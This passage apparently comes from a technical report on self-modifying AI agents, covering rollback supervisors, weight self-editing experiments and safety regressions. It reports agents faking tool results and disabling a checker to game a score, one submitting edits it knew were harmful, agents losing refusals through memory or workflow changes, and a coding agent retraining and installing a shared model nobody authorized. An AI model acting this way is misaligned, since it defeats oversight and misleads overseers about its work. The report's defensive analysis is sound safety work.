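6. Notice. The supervisor sends the agent a message about the outcome, so that the agent knows which version is running.

In the reported test, the approval was automatic, so the test provides no evidence about how well users judge such changes.

The supervisor reads the name of the last good version from a separate record, not from the request, because an old request may name a fallback version that has since turned out to be faulty. A supervisor that relied on the request could keep restarting that version after each failure.

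The supervisor runs outside the part it replaces so that a faulty patch can't disable it. Gödel Agent lacked this protection for its own improvement code, which some of its changes disabled. But the supervisor's separation isn't complete. The two status commands appear to belong to the agent's own software, so a patch could in principle make them report success when something is wrong. The coding agent that writes the patches runs on the same host machine as the supervisor, so it must not be able to write to the supervisor's files. People therefore have to install any changes to the supervisor.

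### What the health checks miss

Three passes in a row can take as little as 10 seconds. The 90-second window gives a slow version time to start, but it doesn't guarantee 90 seconds of observation. If a version passes its first three checks and crashes a minute later, the supervisor has already accepted it.

The rule also makes it easy for unstable versions to pass. Suppose a version fails each check with probability one half, independently of the others. In 18 checks, it has about a 75 percent chance of passing three in a row. If the supervisor instead required the last 12 checks to succeed, the chance would be $0.5^{12}$, or about 1 in 4,000, but every installation would take at least a minute.

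Longer checks of the same kind still wouldn't show whether the agent's answers are good. A patch that drops the user's instructions from long conversations would pass, because the program would keep running and showing signs of life. The version that reads minutes as seconds would also pass. Cai and colleagues don't describe any step in the swap that converts stored data or waits for other conversations to finish.

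A change can improve an agent's answers and still be unwelcome. When Yin and colleagues removed the restrictions on Gödel Agent, its score on the mathematics problems rose to 90.6 percent. They found that it gained mainly by asking more powerful models, such as GPT-4o, for help. A user might not want an agent to send private conversations to another company's model. A health check or a test of the answers would miss this change, but a record of the agent's outside connections would show it.

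### Monitoring after installation

Detecting worse answers takes much longer than detecting a crash. Suppose the old version failed 10 percent of its tasks and the new one fails 20 percent. An alarm set to go off if the new version fails at least 17 of its first 100 tasks would detect the decline about 81 percent of the time. If the failure rate had stayed at 10 percent, the alarm would go off falsely about 2 percent of the time. At 20 tasks a day, 100 tasks take five days, and by then the new version will have failed about ten more tasks than the old one would have.

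The alarm also depends on someone or something recognizing failures. MOSS finds faults through conversation scans and user reports, which could also reveal a bad installation. As Cai and colleagues describe the system, though, these scans and reports lead to another patch, and only failed health checks trigger an automatic rollback. Another patch may suit an old fault that remains, but if the last installation caused the fault, returning to the previous version is usually quicker and safer.

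An older method makes this decision from long-term results. Ren and colleagues trace it to work by Schmidhuber in the 1990s, who called it the success-story algorithm. It keeps a list of changes and undoes the latest ones if they haven't increased the rate at which the system earns rewards. Let $R(t)$ be the total reward up to time $t$, and let $v_1, \dots, v_k$ be the times of the changes still in place. The system keeps all of them only if

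$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t) - R(v_1)}{t - v_1} < \dots < \frac{R(t) - R(v_k)}{t - v_k}$$

Each fraction is the average reward per unit of time since a particular change. Suppose an agent solves 500 tasks in its first 100 hours and then makes a change. It solves 300 tasks in the next 50 hours, makes a second change, and solves 275 in the 50 hours after that. Its average is 5.4 tasks per hour over its whole life, 5.75 since the first change, and 5.5 since the second. The system undoes the second change because 5.5 is lower than 5.75, but keeps the first because 5.75 is higher than 5.4.

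This method counts everything that happens after a change, including the time the agent spends on further changes. It doesn't show whether the change caused the difference. If users brought harder tasks in the last 50 hours, the system would undo a useful change. An installer could reduce this risk by occasionally running the previous version in isolation on copies of the same tasks and comparing the answers.

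### What rollback can't restore

Ren and colleagues describe changes to the harness as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights. This is true of the code, but the agent's data is harder to restore. MOSS returns to an earlier image without changing the user's data, so the old version has to work with whatever the new one wrote. For example, if a new version that stores reminders in seconds instead of minutes saves a half-hour reminder as 1,800 and then fails its health checks, the old version will read that as 1,800 minutes and deliver the reminder after 30 hours.

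Restoring a data backup from before the installation would remove the bad entry, but it would also delete everything users had added since. Marking each entry with the version that wrote it is better, because people or a repair program can then correct the entries from the faulty version and leave the rest alone.

Rollback does not undo actions the system has already taken. If a faulty version emails the wrong price to 50 customers, restoring the old version stops further emails, but someone still has to write to those customers, and some may already have placed orders. A refund or correction can reduce the harm, but it does not undo the original action. The harm from publishing a password or deleting a file that has no backup may be impossible to repair.

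An installer can limit such losses by restricting what a new version may do at first. For the first 100 tasks, for example, the agent could save its emails as drafts for the user to send, move files to a recovery folder instead of deleting them, and ask before it spends money. These restrictions slow the agent down, and users may start to approve every request without reading it, so they are best applied only to actions that are hard to reverse. They are also best enforced outside the agent's code, so that the new version can't remove them.

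## Changing the agent's own weights and network

An agent can also change its language model, but only if it has access to the weights. Agents that use a commercial model over the internet don't. An agent that runs an open model on its own hardware can edit the model like any other file.

Installing new weights is in some ways simpler than installing new code. If only the numbers change, the new file has the same format as the old one, and a rollback means loading the old file again. Any answer in progress should still finish before the switch. A model stores intermediate results for the text so far as it writes, and the new weights would otherwise have to work with results that the old weights computed.

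### How weights differ from code

Unlike code, which comes with function names, comments and error messages, a weight is only a number, such as 0.191, among millions or billions of others. Hindustan Times notes that even a specialist who knew the numbers were weights would struggle to work out what the model was trained to do.

t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box* explains that an ordinary network spreads even simple concepts over neurons in different parts of the model, and that a single neuron can represent several unrelated features. No single weight controls spelling, for example, and an edit meant to improve spelling may affect something else.

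In other ways, weights tolerate edits better than code does. Any finite number is a valid weight, so an edit can't cause a syntax error. A small enough change to the weights also shifts the probability of each next word only slightly. Code usually can't be changed this gradually. For example, a programmer can replace "less than" with "greater than", but can't change the comparison by one percent.

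How well a model tolerates a change to its weights depends on the size of the change as well as its location. In one test in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, the researchers replaced eight rows of one matrix with random numbers. These rows held about 0.0005 percent of the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model. When the random numbers were 20 times as spread out as the matrix's normal values, the model solved 70.8 percent of a set of easy problems, compared with 69.8 percent before. At 60 times the normal spread it solved 66.7 percent, and at 200 times it solved none.

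### A model that edits itself

The main experiments in the same paper gave this model, Qwen3.5-27B, the task of improving its own mathematics. Each session started with the model's graded answers to 256 practice problems. In each turn, the model could then do one of three things:

- run Python code that reads or replaces weights
- answer practice problems with the edited weights, the unedited weights or both
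- read hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next

The model could run code 200 times but the network only 20 times. The software blocked training, so the model had to work out every change itself. The software also blocked certain shortcuts, such as multiplying a whole matrix by one number, which would act like a change in how randomly the model picks its words.

The model judged its edits with a paired test, in which both versions answer the same $m$ problems with the same random seeds. Let $d_i$ be the share of answers to problem $i$ that the edited version gets right, minus the share that the unedited version gets right. The estimated gain is the average of these differences, and its standard error depends on how much they vary:

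$$\text{gain} = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_m}{m}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences.

In one test, the edited and unedited versions each answered 39 problems three times, giving 117 pairs of answers. Only the edited version was right in 14 pairs, and only the unedited version in 4, so the estimated gain was $(14-4)/117$, or 8.5 percentage points. Averaging the results for each problem first avoids treating three answers to the same problem as independent evidence.

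In its first session, the model noticed that it often found the right answer and then kept writing. In one case, it repeated four sentences until it ran out of tokens. The model compared its hidden states in that answer with those in a finished one, and weakened the difference between them in ten matrices. The edit helped on ten looping problems that the model had picked, but made almost no difference on a broader set of 30, so the model withdrew it.

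The second session limited answers to 4,096 tokens instead of 16,384, which made tests faster. At this limit, 80.5 percent of the practice answers ran out of tokens, but 96 percent of those that finished were correct. The model first edited late layers, where finished and unfinished answers differed most, and its tests showed that most of these edits did harm. It then moved to layer 8. From 20 answers of each kind, it calculated the direction $u$ that leads from the average hidden state of finished answers to that of unfinished ones, and changed the two matrices through which the layer writes its output:

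$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

This removes 5 percent of the matrix's output along $u$ and leaves the rest unchanged. If the output has 10 units along $u$ and 3 units at a right angle to it, the edit reduces the 10 to 9.5 and keeps the 3. The formula changes many weights, but people can read it as easily as a line of code.

On the 39 practice problems, accuracy rose from 22.4 to 29.6 percent. On 490 new problems, with eight answers to each, it rose only from 57.2 to 58.3 percent, which was barely significant. The first gain is exaggerated because the model had used the practice problems to find the edit. Answers to the new problems could also use up to 16,384 tokens, so fewer ran out of tokens and the edit had fewer to fix.

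The researchers then added a safeguard. Before the model decided whether to submit an edit, the software tested the edit once on reserved problems that the model could neither read nor use, and showed it the result. In eight sessions under this rule, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times. Accuracy on the 490 problems was originally 57.2 percent. The edit from the second session raised it to 61.3 percent, and the one from the eighth raised it to 63.8 percent, 6.6 points above the original. Both gains are far too large to be chance.

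The best edit added 0.5 to the time-step bias in every linear-attention layer. These layers keep a running summary of the text, and the bias helps determine how quickly that summary fades. Faster fading may help the model stop repeating a sentence, which would be consistent with fewer answers running out of tokens after the edit.

The paper presents the sessions as a steady rise, because each submitted edit was better than the one it replaced. But every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. Three independent attempts of similar average quality would appear in rising order one time in six. The experiment therefore shows that the model can improve itself in one step, but not that it can build one improvement on another. The test problems also came from the same pool of mathematics as the practice problems, so the results don't show how the edits affected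 the model's other abilities.

### Finding a fault in a damaged copy

An edit to a healthy model may fail because no local edit could have helped, so the researchers also gave the model a task they knew had a solution. They damaged a copy of the model by overwriting the eight rows in layer 30 with the strongest noise, and told the model only that some values were corrupted.

The model first found that hidden states in the copy grew sharply from layer to layer, and it edited the earliest layers on the guess that the fault was there. This didn't help. It then calculated the ratio of the largest weight to the typical weight in each output matrix it examined. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most about 162 in the others. The model limited every weight in the damaged matrix to 15 times the typical size, and did the same in 19 matrices in early layers on the assumption that the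 damage was widespread.

| Version | Solved, out of 200 new problems |
|---|---|
| Undamaged model | 58.5% |
| Damaged copy | 0.0% |
| Damaged copy with the model's full repair | 33.0% |
| Damaged copy with only the repair to layer 30 | 55.0% |
| Damaged copy with only the other 19 changes | 0.5% |

The correct diagnosis added 55 points, and the unnecessary changes then removed 22. Testing the layer 30 repair by itself would have revealed this, but the model never did so. The repair didn't restore the lost values. The repaired rows were still random and had almost no correlation with the originals, but they were small enough that the rest of the network could function despite them.

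The repair worked on tasks unlike those used to find it. On six sets of image tasks, accuracy rose from 7.3 to 70.2 percent, which is 83 percent of the undamaged model's accuracy.

The experiment is more useful as a test of diagnosis than as a method of recovery. The undamaged version of the model made the repair, so a clean copy of the weights existed and an installer could have loaded it instead. File access wasn't blocked, so the researchers checked all the code from these sessions and found that no model had opened the original weights.

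### What the smaller models did

The researchers gave three smaller models from the same family the same task and tools.

| Model | Code runs that failed | Tests of its own edits | Outcome for its own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 90% | 0 | Made no edit |
| 4 billion | 12% | 17 | Changed up to 240 groups of weights, then withdrew the edit |
| 9 billion | 37% | 18 | Submitted an edit that reduced accuracy from 47.5% to 0.0% |
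| 27 billion, second session | 12% | 15 | Submitted an edit that raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3% |

The smallest model never tested its own performance, and wrote that it was "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4-billion-parameter model tested its edits often. In each test, the original weights solved 40 to 50 percent of the problems and the edited weights solved none. The model still kept adding edits until the end of the session, when it undid them all.

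The 9-billion-parameter model tested its edits only on a few problems that it already failed, so the tests couldn't show a loss. It concluded that its changes had made things worse or had no effect, then submitted them anyway. In its repair session, its code printed the spread of values in each output matrix. The damaged matrix had about eight times the spread of any other, but the model didn't notice.

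The paper concludes that the ability to rewrite one's own weights emerges with scale. The models' results differed greatly, but each smaller model completed only one session on its own weights. The 27-billion-parameter model also failed to submit anything in its first session and in five of the eight later ones, so a small model might occasionally succeed. All four models had the same tools for changing weights, but in these sessions they clearly differed in how they used their test results.

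### When one model edits another

A stronger model can also do the editing. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post by Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab from 2 November 2026, reports work on this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 800 million parameters, and let it run code and test the smaller model on practice problems. By this report's definition, Astra wasn't modifying itself, but an agent could use the same method on a small model that it runs.

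The smaller model tended to repeat parts of its reasoning until it ran out of tokens. According to the Russian article *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), Astra traced the repetition to a direction in layers 15 and 19 and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016 percent of the total.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| Answers on MATH-500 that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens | 93% | 33.1% |
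| GSM8K, school mathematics | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 21% | 62.3% |

The model probably didn't learn any mathematics from this. It was already able to solve many of the problems but seldom finished an answer. The same method produced no significant improvement in Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely gets stuck in loops. Gemma's mistakes were ordinary errors in arithmetic and algebra, with no single local cause to correct.

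The large gains for Qwen and the failure with Gemma suggest that editing weights works best when one fault suppresses abilities that the model already has. The 27-billion-parameter model's edits to itself fit this pattern, as they mainly helped it finish answers. Its original fault was also less severe, which may explain why the gains were so much smaller than Astra's.

The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business site Инк, but Astra's method needed no training run. Astra also worked out from weights alone which of several video games a small network could play, and wrote the weights of new game-playing networks from scratch. Hindustan Times cautions that the edited models were thousands of times smaller than Astra. It also reports that Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who wasn't involved, thinks Astra's ability probably came from training that included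 earlier experiments in which people did the same. Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* reports that the MIT group published complete logs, including the code and the edited networks, so other researchers can check the work.

### Training on self-written notes

A model that lacks knowledge needs new information rather than the removal of a fault. Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL), an earlier MIT system, lets a model write its own training material, called a self-edit. A self-edit contains training data and sometimes settings such as the size or number of training steps. An ordinary training algorithm then uses it to change the weights, so the model doesn't choose the new weights itself.

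The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes* describes two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes notes, called self-edits, stating facts that follow from it. From a paragraph about a historic city, for example, it might write separate statements about the city's location, age and cultural role. The system trains the model on these notes, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing the passage again. In the outer loop, the model writes several self-edits, and the system keeps those that led to better answers and trains the model to write more like them.

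The inner loop uses low-rank adapters, which add a small correction to a large matrix instead of changing each number separately. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, the correction is

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ might have 4,000 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ 8 rows and 4,000 columns. The training algorithm then has to set 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. This keeps each update cheap enough to try many self-edits.

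Qwen2.5-7B answered about 33 percent of the questions before it saw the passages, and training on the original text barely helped. El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial que puede escribir su propio* (2025) reports that training on SEAL's notes worked better than training on notes by GPT-4.1. In a separate test of learning from a few examples, SEAL succeeded 72.5 percent of the time, more often than the same kind of training did with self-edits from a model that hadn't learned to write them. The outer loop therefore taught the model to prepare its own training better.

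Each update can damage what the model learned before, because new facts share weights with old ones. When the researchers applied one self-edit after another, performance on earlier tasks fell considerably. Adding a note to a file doesn't have this problem, because it leaves earlier notes intact.

### Adding layers during training

Editing weights leaves the network's architecture unchanged. In *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), the AI company doubleAI reports early results from putting a coding agent inside a training run and letting it change the architecture too. The company's figures need independent confirmation.

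The agent looks for something the network isn't learning. One of its instruments, which doubleAI calls the phantom gradient, measures where the network has an "unmet demand". The agent then writes a small program, called a code layer, and inserts it between existing layers. Ordinary training continues around the new layer and adjusts how much the network relies on it. The agent may also change the training data, the goal of training and the rule for updating weights.

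A simple formula shows how a designer can add such a layer without breaking a network that already works. If $h$ is the hidden state and $c(h)$ is what the new layer computes, the next layer receives

$$h' = h + g \cdot c(h)$$

If $g$ starts at zero, the network at first behaves exactly as before. Training then increases $g$ if the new layer helps, so the network changes gradually, whereas adding a layer normally changes it abruptly.

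doubleAI's clearest example involves classical algorithms. A network trained on problems of certain sizes solved those sizes but failed on sizes in between, even after twice as much training. It might, for instance, sort lists of 8 and 16 items but not lists of 12. Code layers raised accuracy on the in-between sizes from 33 to 79 percent. The result is plausible, because a program can apply the same rule to a list of any length, while training rewards any shortcut that works for the sizes it includes.

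In another experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both the agent and the model being modified. It used a code layer that reads its own hidden states, and its score on two mathematics contests rose from 64 to 71 percent. If the contests had 60 problems in total, the gain would be about four problems, so its reliability depends on how often the company repeated the test and how many other layers the agent tried first.

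NEAT also grows networks, but it makes its additions at random. doubleAI's agent chooses each addition by examining the network, though it ranks several candidates before installing one.

### Random changes to trained weights

Random changes to weights work much better than the record of random edits to code would suggest. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applied an old method of random search to language models with billions of parameters and found that it could match or beat common forms of reinforcement learning. In each round, the method makes about 30 copies of the model and adds different random noise $\epsilon_i$ to the weights of each. It tests the copies and converts their scores into numbers $s_i$ that are positive for copies better than the average and negative for worse ones. The new weights are

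$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\epsilon_i$$

where $N$ is the number of copies and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

Suppose the noise added to one weight in four copies is $+0.001$, $-0.001$, $+0.002$ and $-0.002$, and the copies' scores $s_i$ are $0.5$, $-0.5$, $1$ and $-1$. The average of noise times score is $0.00125$, so the method raises the weight, because copies with a higher value did better. The noise is random, but the update uses evidence about which noise helped, so by this report's definition it is a directed change built from random trials.

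*Neural Thickets* (2026) uses an even simpler procedure. It makes many randomly changed copies of a trained model, tests each once, keeps the best, and combines their answers by vote. This was competitive with standard training methods on large models. The paper attributes this to large, well-trained models having many slight variants that are better at particular tasks, while such variants of small models are very rare. The drawback of voting is that several models have to answer every question.

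Both methods depend on small steps. If the noise is small, the change in the model's average score is approximately

$$\Delta S \approx g \cdot \epsilon - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^{\top}K\epsilon$$

Here $g$ describes how the score responds to each weight, and $K$ describes how the score curves. The first term is as likely to be positive as negative. Near a well-trained model, the second term usually lowers the score. Halving the noise halves the first term but divides the second by four, so with small enough noise, nearly half of all random changes help, though only slightly.

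If the first term typically adds or removes one percentage point and the second subtracts 0.2, about 42 percent of random changes are improvements, and the best of 30 is expected to gain about 1.8 points. That best copy is hard to identify, because a test on 200 problems has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The copy with the highest score is often just lucky, and its expected real gain is only about a third of a point. This is a reason to combine the evidence from many copies, by averaging or voting, instead of relying on the top scorer.

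Random edits to code are less likely to help than small random changes to weights. In experiments by Schulte and colleagues, only about one in 800 random edits repaired a planted bug, because most edits either break something or change nothing that matters. Two small changes to the same weights can also usually be averaged, unlike two useful code patches. And each weight change reveals a little about which direction is better, whereas half of a two-part code repair may look no different from a useless edit. The success of random weight changes is compatible with Fisher's model, in which small steps often help, but only a little.

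The smaller Qwen models broke themselves by adding random noise to their weights, which seems to contradict this, but their noise was nearly as large as the weights themselves. The 9-billion-parameter model proposed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, while the values in its undamaged MLP output matrices (one of the two kinds of matrix through which each layer writes its output) had a standard deviation of at most 0.0124. The model also submitted its edit without any test showing that it helped, whereas the successful methods discard or outvote the copies that do badly.

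Evolution strategies also need far more tests than the 27-billion-parameter model had. In the later sessions, one run of the network could test up to four edits side by side, so 20 runs allowed at most 80 edited versions, or fewer than three rounds of 30 copies. With so few tests, reading its hidden states first was sensible. The paired tests can't show how much this diagnosis contributed, because they compare the edited model with the original rather than with randomly edited versions. The best edit raised one setting by the same amount in every linear-attention layer, and a search over a few dozen such simple adjustments might also have found it. Running searches with and without the diagnosis, each with the same number of tests, would show whether the diagnosis or the testing produced the improvement.

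## How tested changes still cause harm

A larger test reduces the influence of luck, but it can't reveal harm that it doesn't measure. Suppose a test checks only whether a coding agent fixes bugs. A change that helps the agent fix more bugs but also makes it careless with passwords will pass, whether the test has 60 tasks or 60,000.

### A higher score without the result

In an appendix to the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Zhang and colleagues describe an attempt to stop a coding agent from reporting work it hadn't done. When the input grew very long, the agent's language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one log, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none of them.

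The researchers ran the system for 150 rounds and tested each new agent on three SWE-bench tasks. They thought three were enough because an agent that invents tool results on one task will probably do so on others. For each task, an agent earned one point if a checker found no invented tool use in its logs. It could then earn a second point by using a real tool in every call to the language model.

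One agent averaged 1.67 points after its ancestors had first improved the records of tool use and then tried several remedies, such as deleting reports of tools that hadn't run. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, without solving the problem. It had disabled the checker by changing its own record-keeping, even though it had been instructed to leave that part of the records alone. An acceptance rule based on scores alone would have favored this agent over the first, whose score was legitimate. The tampering was visible only in the code, as a short edit to one file that removed something the checker needed.

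The agent may not have set out to cheat. It couldn't read the checking code while it modified itself, and the edit looks like routine tidying. But a search rewards a change that defeats the test whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose that 1 proposal in 100 defeats the test and always passes, while only 10 percent of the honest proposals pass. The share of accepted changes that defeat the test is then

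$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.1} \approx 0.09$$

so selection has made these changes about nine times as common as they were among the proposals.

Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of gaming less often when the checking code was hidden from the agent. A stronger protection is to collect the evidence outside the agent's code. The program that runs the tools could record each call in a file that the agent can't write to, and the checker could compare the agent's claims with that file. The trusted runtime for the Lean proof agents works on the same principle. Zhang and colleagues go further and suggest giving the system a part that it can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

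Even with a protected record, an agent could earn the second point by running a useless command at every step. When a score is unusually good, like the perfect score after only two changes in this experiment, someone should therefore read the code before the system adopts it.

### Losses that the test didn't measure

An agent can also do what the test rewards and get worse at something else. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looked for such losses in agents that changed in four ways: by training their own weights, storing memories, making or adopting tools, and revising their workflow (the sequence of steps in which they produce and combine answers). Much of the study concerns refusals. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for malicious software, but ordinary performance tests don't include any.

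| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with a warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent's memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| | Harmful requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| A coding workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| | Harmful requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Memory of how people rated earlier actions | Actions against the interests of users or the business | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

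The coding agent with the memory used Qwen3-Coder-480B. It worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down strategies, which the researchers then gave it along with the harmful requests. Its weights never changed. A likely explanation is that every SWE-bench task is meant to be solved, so the agent collected advice on finding solutions and none on when to decline. Also, when an agent refuses 99.4 percent of harmful requests, any large change in that rate has to be a drop. The figures don't show whether these particular strategies caused the effect or whether any long block of coding advice would have had a similar one.

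The workflow came from AFlow, a program that searches for the sequence of steps that solves the most coding problems. AFlow started with a single answer. After 20 rounds of search, its best workflow produced three independent answers and then chose among them, which looks harmless. But the choosing step could prefer a detailed answer to a cautious one, and for a harmful request the detailed answer is the dangerous one. Suppose each answer is a refusal with probability 0.363, independently of the others, and the workflow picks a refusal only when it has nothing else. It then refuses with probability

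$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

This is close to the measured 5.6 percent, though the match may be partly luck, because three answers to the same request aren't really independent.

The experiment with ratings used cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Agents read records of earlier actions and the feedback each had received, then handled a new case. Many repeated whatever had received good feedback before. When a user had been shot, one medical agent offered only reassurance and advice to breathe deeply. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the 71.8 percent measures how easily a memory can mislead an agent, and the rate in ordinary use could be quite different. They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which the agent built up its own memory. It behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating.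 It then associated refunds with good ratings, and its safety fell sharply.

Self-training caused harm more gradually. In Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Over 200 training steps, the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell, although the training material contained nothing openly harmful. Another agent, which operates a computer through its screen, trained itself on tasks chosen in response to its failures. After the training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing sites.

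A new tool carries a different risk, because it can be safe for the task that prompted it and unsafe for the next. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. For example, the first task might lead the agent to write a tool that unpacks an archive into a folder, and the second might supply an archive built to write files outside that folder. Across eight language models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5 percent of the time on average. In about half of those cases the tool was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Agents were even worse at judging other people's code. When the researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, the best agent refused to make a tool from them only 7.3 percent of the time.

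The remedies the researchers tried helped only partly. The coding agent's refusal rate had fallen by 45 percentage points, and telling the agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules recovered 12.5 of them. A safety instruction in the workflow's choosing step recovered 7.5 of the 30.7 points lost there. Extra safety training after self-training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level. An instruction to assess outside code before adopting it worked much better, raising refusals from 7.3 to 69.0 percent. That test used only malicious projects, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the agent would also reject. For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool for known weaknesses and checking it again when the agent uses it in a new setting, but they did not test this.

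Most of these remedies are sentences in a prompt, which a self-modifying agent may be able to delete. A more dependable approach is to include refusals in the acceptance rule. Let $S$ be an agent's score on ordinary tasks and $Q$ the share of harmful requests it refuses. The system adopts a candidate $c$ in place of its parent $p$ only if

$$S(c) > S(p) \quad \text{and} \quad Q(c) \geq Q(o) - m$$

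where $o$ is the original agent and $m$ is a small permitted loss. Comparing refusals with those of the original, and not those of the parent, keeps permitted losses from adding up.

A fairly small test can enforce the second condition. Suppose the original agent fails to refuse 1 percent of harmful requests, and the system tests each candidate on 200 such requests and rejects any that fails to refuse 6 or more. This rule would wrongly reject 1.6 percent of candidates that are as careful as the original, and it would catch about 94 percent of those that fail on 5 percent of requests. It would almost certainly have stopped the memory and workflow changes in the table.

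However, the rule protects only the properties someone thought to measure, and each one needs its own test. A refusal test, for example, wouldn't have found the flawed tools. Zhou and colleagues similarly point out that code can pass its functional tests and still be insecure.

### Changes that nobody asked for

In all these experiments, people had set up a system meant to change itself. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes a coding agent that changed itself while fixing something else. Irregular, a lab that tests the security of AI systems, used two copies of one open-weights model (a model whose weights people can download and run themselves). One copy ran an application that translated plain-language requests into a query language, and the other ran a coding agent that maintained the application. Both copies loaded their weights from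 the same source.

Irregular had invented the query language for the experiment, and the application at first translated none of the held-out requests correctly. The researchers told the coding agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to make the system handle their queries, without mentioning training or replacing the model. The agent traced the problem to the model, trained it further and installed the result. Every later run of the coding agent also used the new weights.

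How often agents proposed training depended strongly on their ability and their surroundings. They did so more often when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less often when the application's own code offered a clear repair. Capable models proposed training even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, although they were less reliable at completing the whole update. The experiments show that an ordinary request can lead to self-modification. But because the researchers gave the agent everything it needed, including a way to put a new model into service, the results are a poor guide to how common this is in companies' systems.

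The agent's diagnosis was reasonable, since the model didn't know the language. The danger is that testing the application's translations doesn't reveal what else the training changed. Irregular demonstrated two such effects. In one experiment, the new model absorbed sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the source. In another, it stopped refusing something it had earlier learned to refuse. Both effects reached every service and coding agent that used the shared model. Deleting the original document wouldn't remove the information from the weights, and even rolling back the model can't retract an answer that someone has already read.

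Irregular argues that training a model and installing one may each be legitimate, but that an agent able to do both can make lasting changes that nobody separately authorized. It therefore recommends controls on whether the agent may modify the model at all, and on how people evaluate and approve the model that results. A company could apply this advice in several ways:

- Store the weights where the coding agent cannot overwrite them.
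- Provide training tools only for jobs that require them.
- Let a separate process install new models, and only after someone has approved them.
- Give the coding agent its own copy of the weights, so that repairing an application can't change the agent.
- Before replacing a shared model, run the tests of every service that uses it.

Telling the agent where to make the repair should also help, since agents proposed training less often when they had a clear alternative. But this instruction can't replace enforced limits.

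### How small risks add up

Suppose an agent has adopted 80 changes, and each had a 1 percent chance of causing hidden damage, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them did is

$$1 - 0.99^{80} \approx 0.55$$

To keep the total risk at 5 percent, each change could have a risk of only about 1 in 1,560.

Real changes are seldom independent, because the same tests approve all of them. A gap in those tests concentrates the damage in fewer companies. If nine companies in ten have tests that catch all damage, while the tenth has a gap that lets 10 percent of adopted changes do harm, the average risk per change is still 1 percent. But the chance that a company suffers any damage from 80 changes is about 10 percent, compared with 55 percent if the changes were independent. The average number of damaging changes per company remains 0.8, but the company with the gap has about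 eight and the others have none.

Two changes can also be harmless separately and harmful together. One change might save the output of commands to a notes file so that the agent can consult it later. Another might attach the notes file to bug reports. Together they can send passwords to strangers. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of changes:

$$\frac{80 \times 79}{2} = 3{,}160$$

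Among 80 changes, there are 3,160 pairs. If each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of interacting badly, independently of the others, the chance of at least one bad pair is about 27 percent. With 160 changes, there are 12,720 pairs, and the chance is about 72 percent.

Some changes also make later ones riskier. For example, if a change makes the improver skip part of its diagnosis, all later proposals will be worse. Weight updates can cause cumulative harm more directly by overwriting what the model learned earlier, as repeated self-edits did in SEAL.

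Running every safety test on every candidate is impractical for most systems. They can instead run a short test on each candidate and, after every ten changes or so, a much broader test that compares the current agent with the original. The broader test catches losses too small to notice after a single change. Suppose the original agent refuses 99 percent of harmful requests, and each change lowers this by half a percentage point. In a test with 200 requests, a single change adds one failure on average, which is too few to distinguish from chance. After 40 changes, the agent fails to refuse about 42 of the requests, compared with about 2 for the original.

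Regular tests also help people find the cause. In the customer service simulation, Shao and colleagues tested the agent after every ten rounds, so they knew the collapse had happened between rounds 50 and 60, and they used the logs from those rounds to trace it to the refund. If the system keeps an archive of its versions, it can also test the middle one to find which half of the history contains the drop, then repeat the process in that half. Seven tests are enough to find one bad change among 80. This search works when performance drops suddenly and stays low. In a gradual decline like the one during Absolute-Zero's training, no single step is responsible, and the agent may have to return to a much older version.

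The original version must still run, with the same language model and its original memory, or the comparison will mix the agent's changes with other differences. The original version may also be a poor standard. AFlow's starting workflow refused only 36.3 percent of harmful requests, so a successor that only matched it would still be unsafe. If the broader test has the same gap as the short one, it will miss the same damage, so people need to add new tests as the agent gains tools and abilities.

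### What a human reviewer can check

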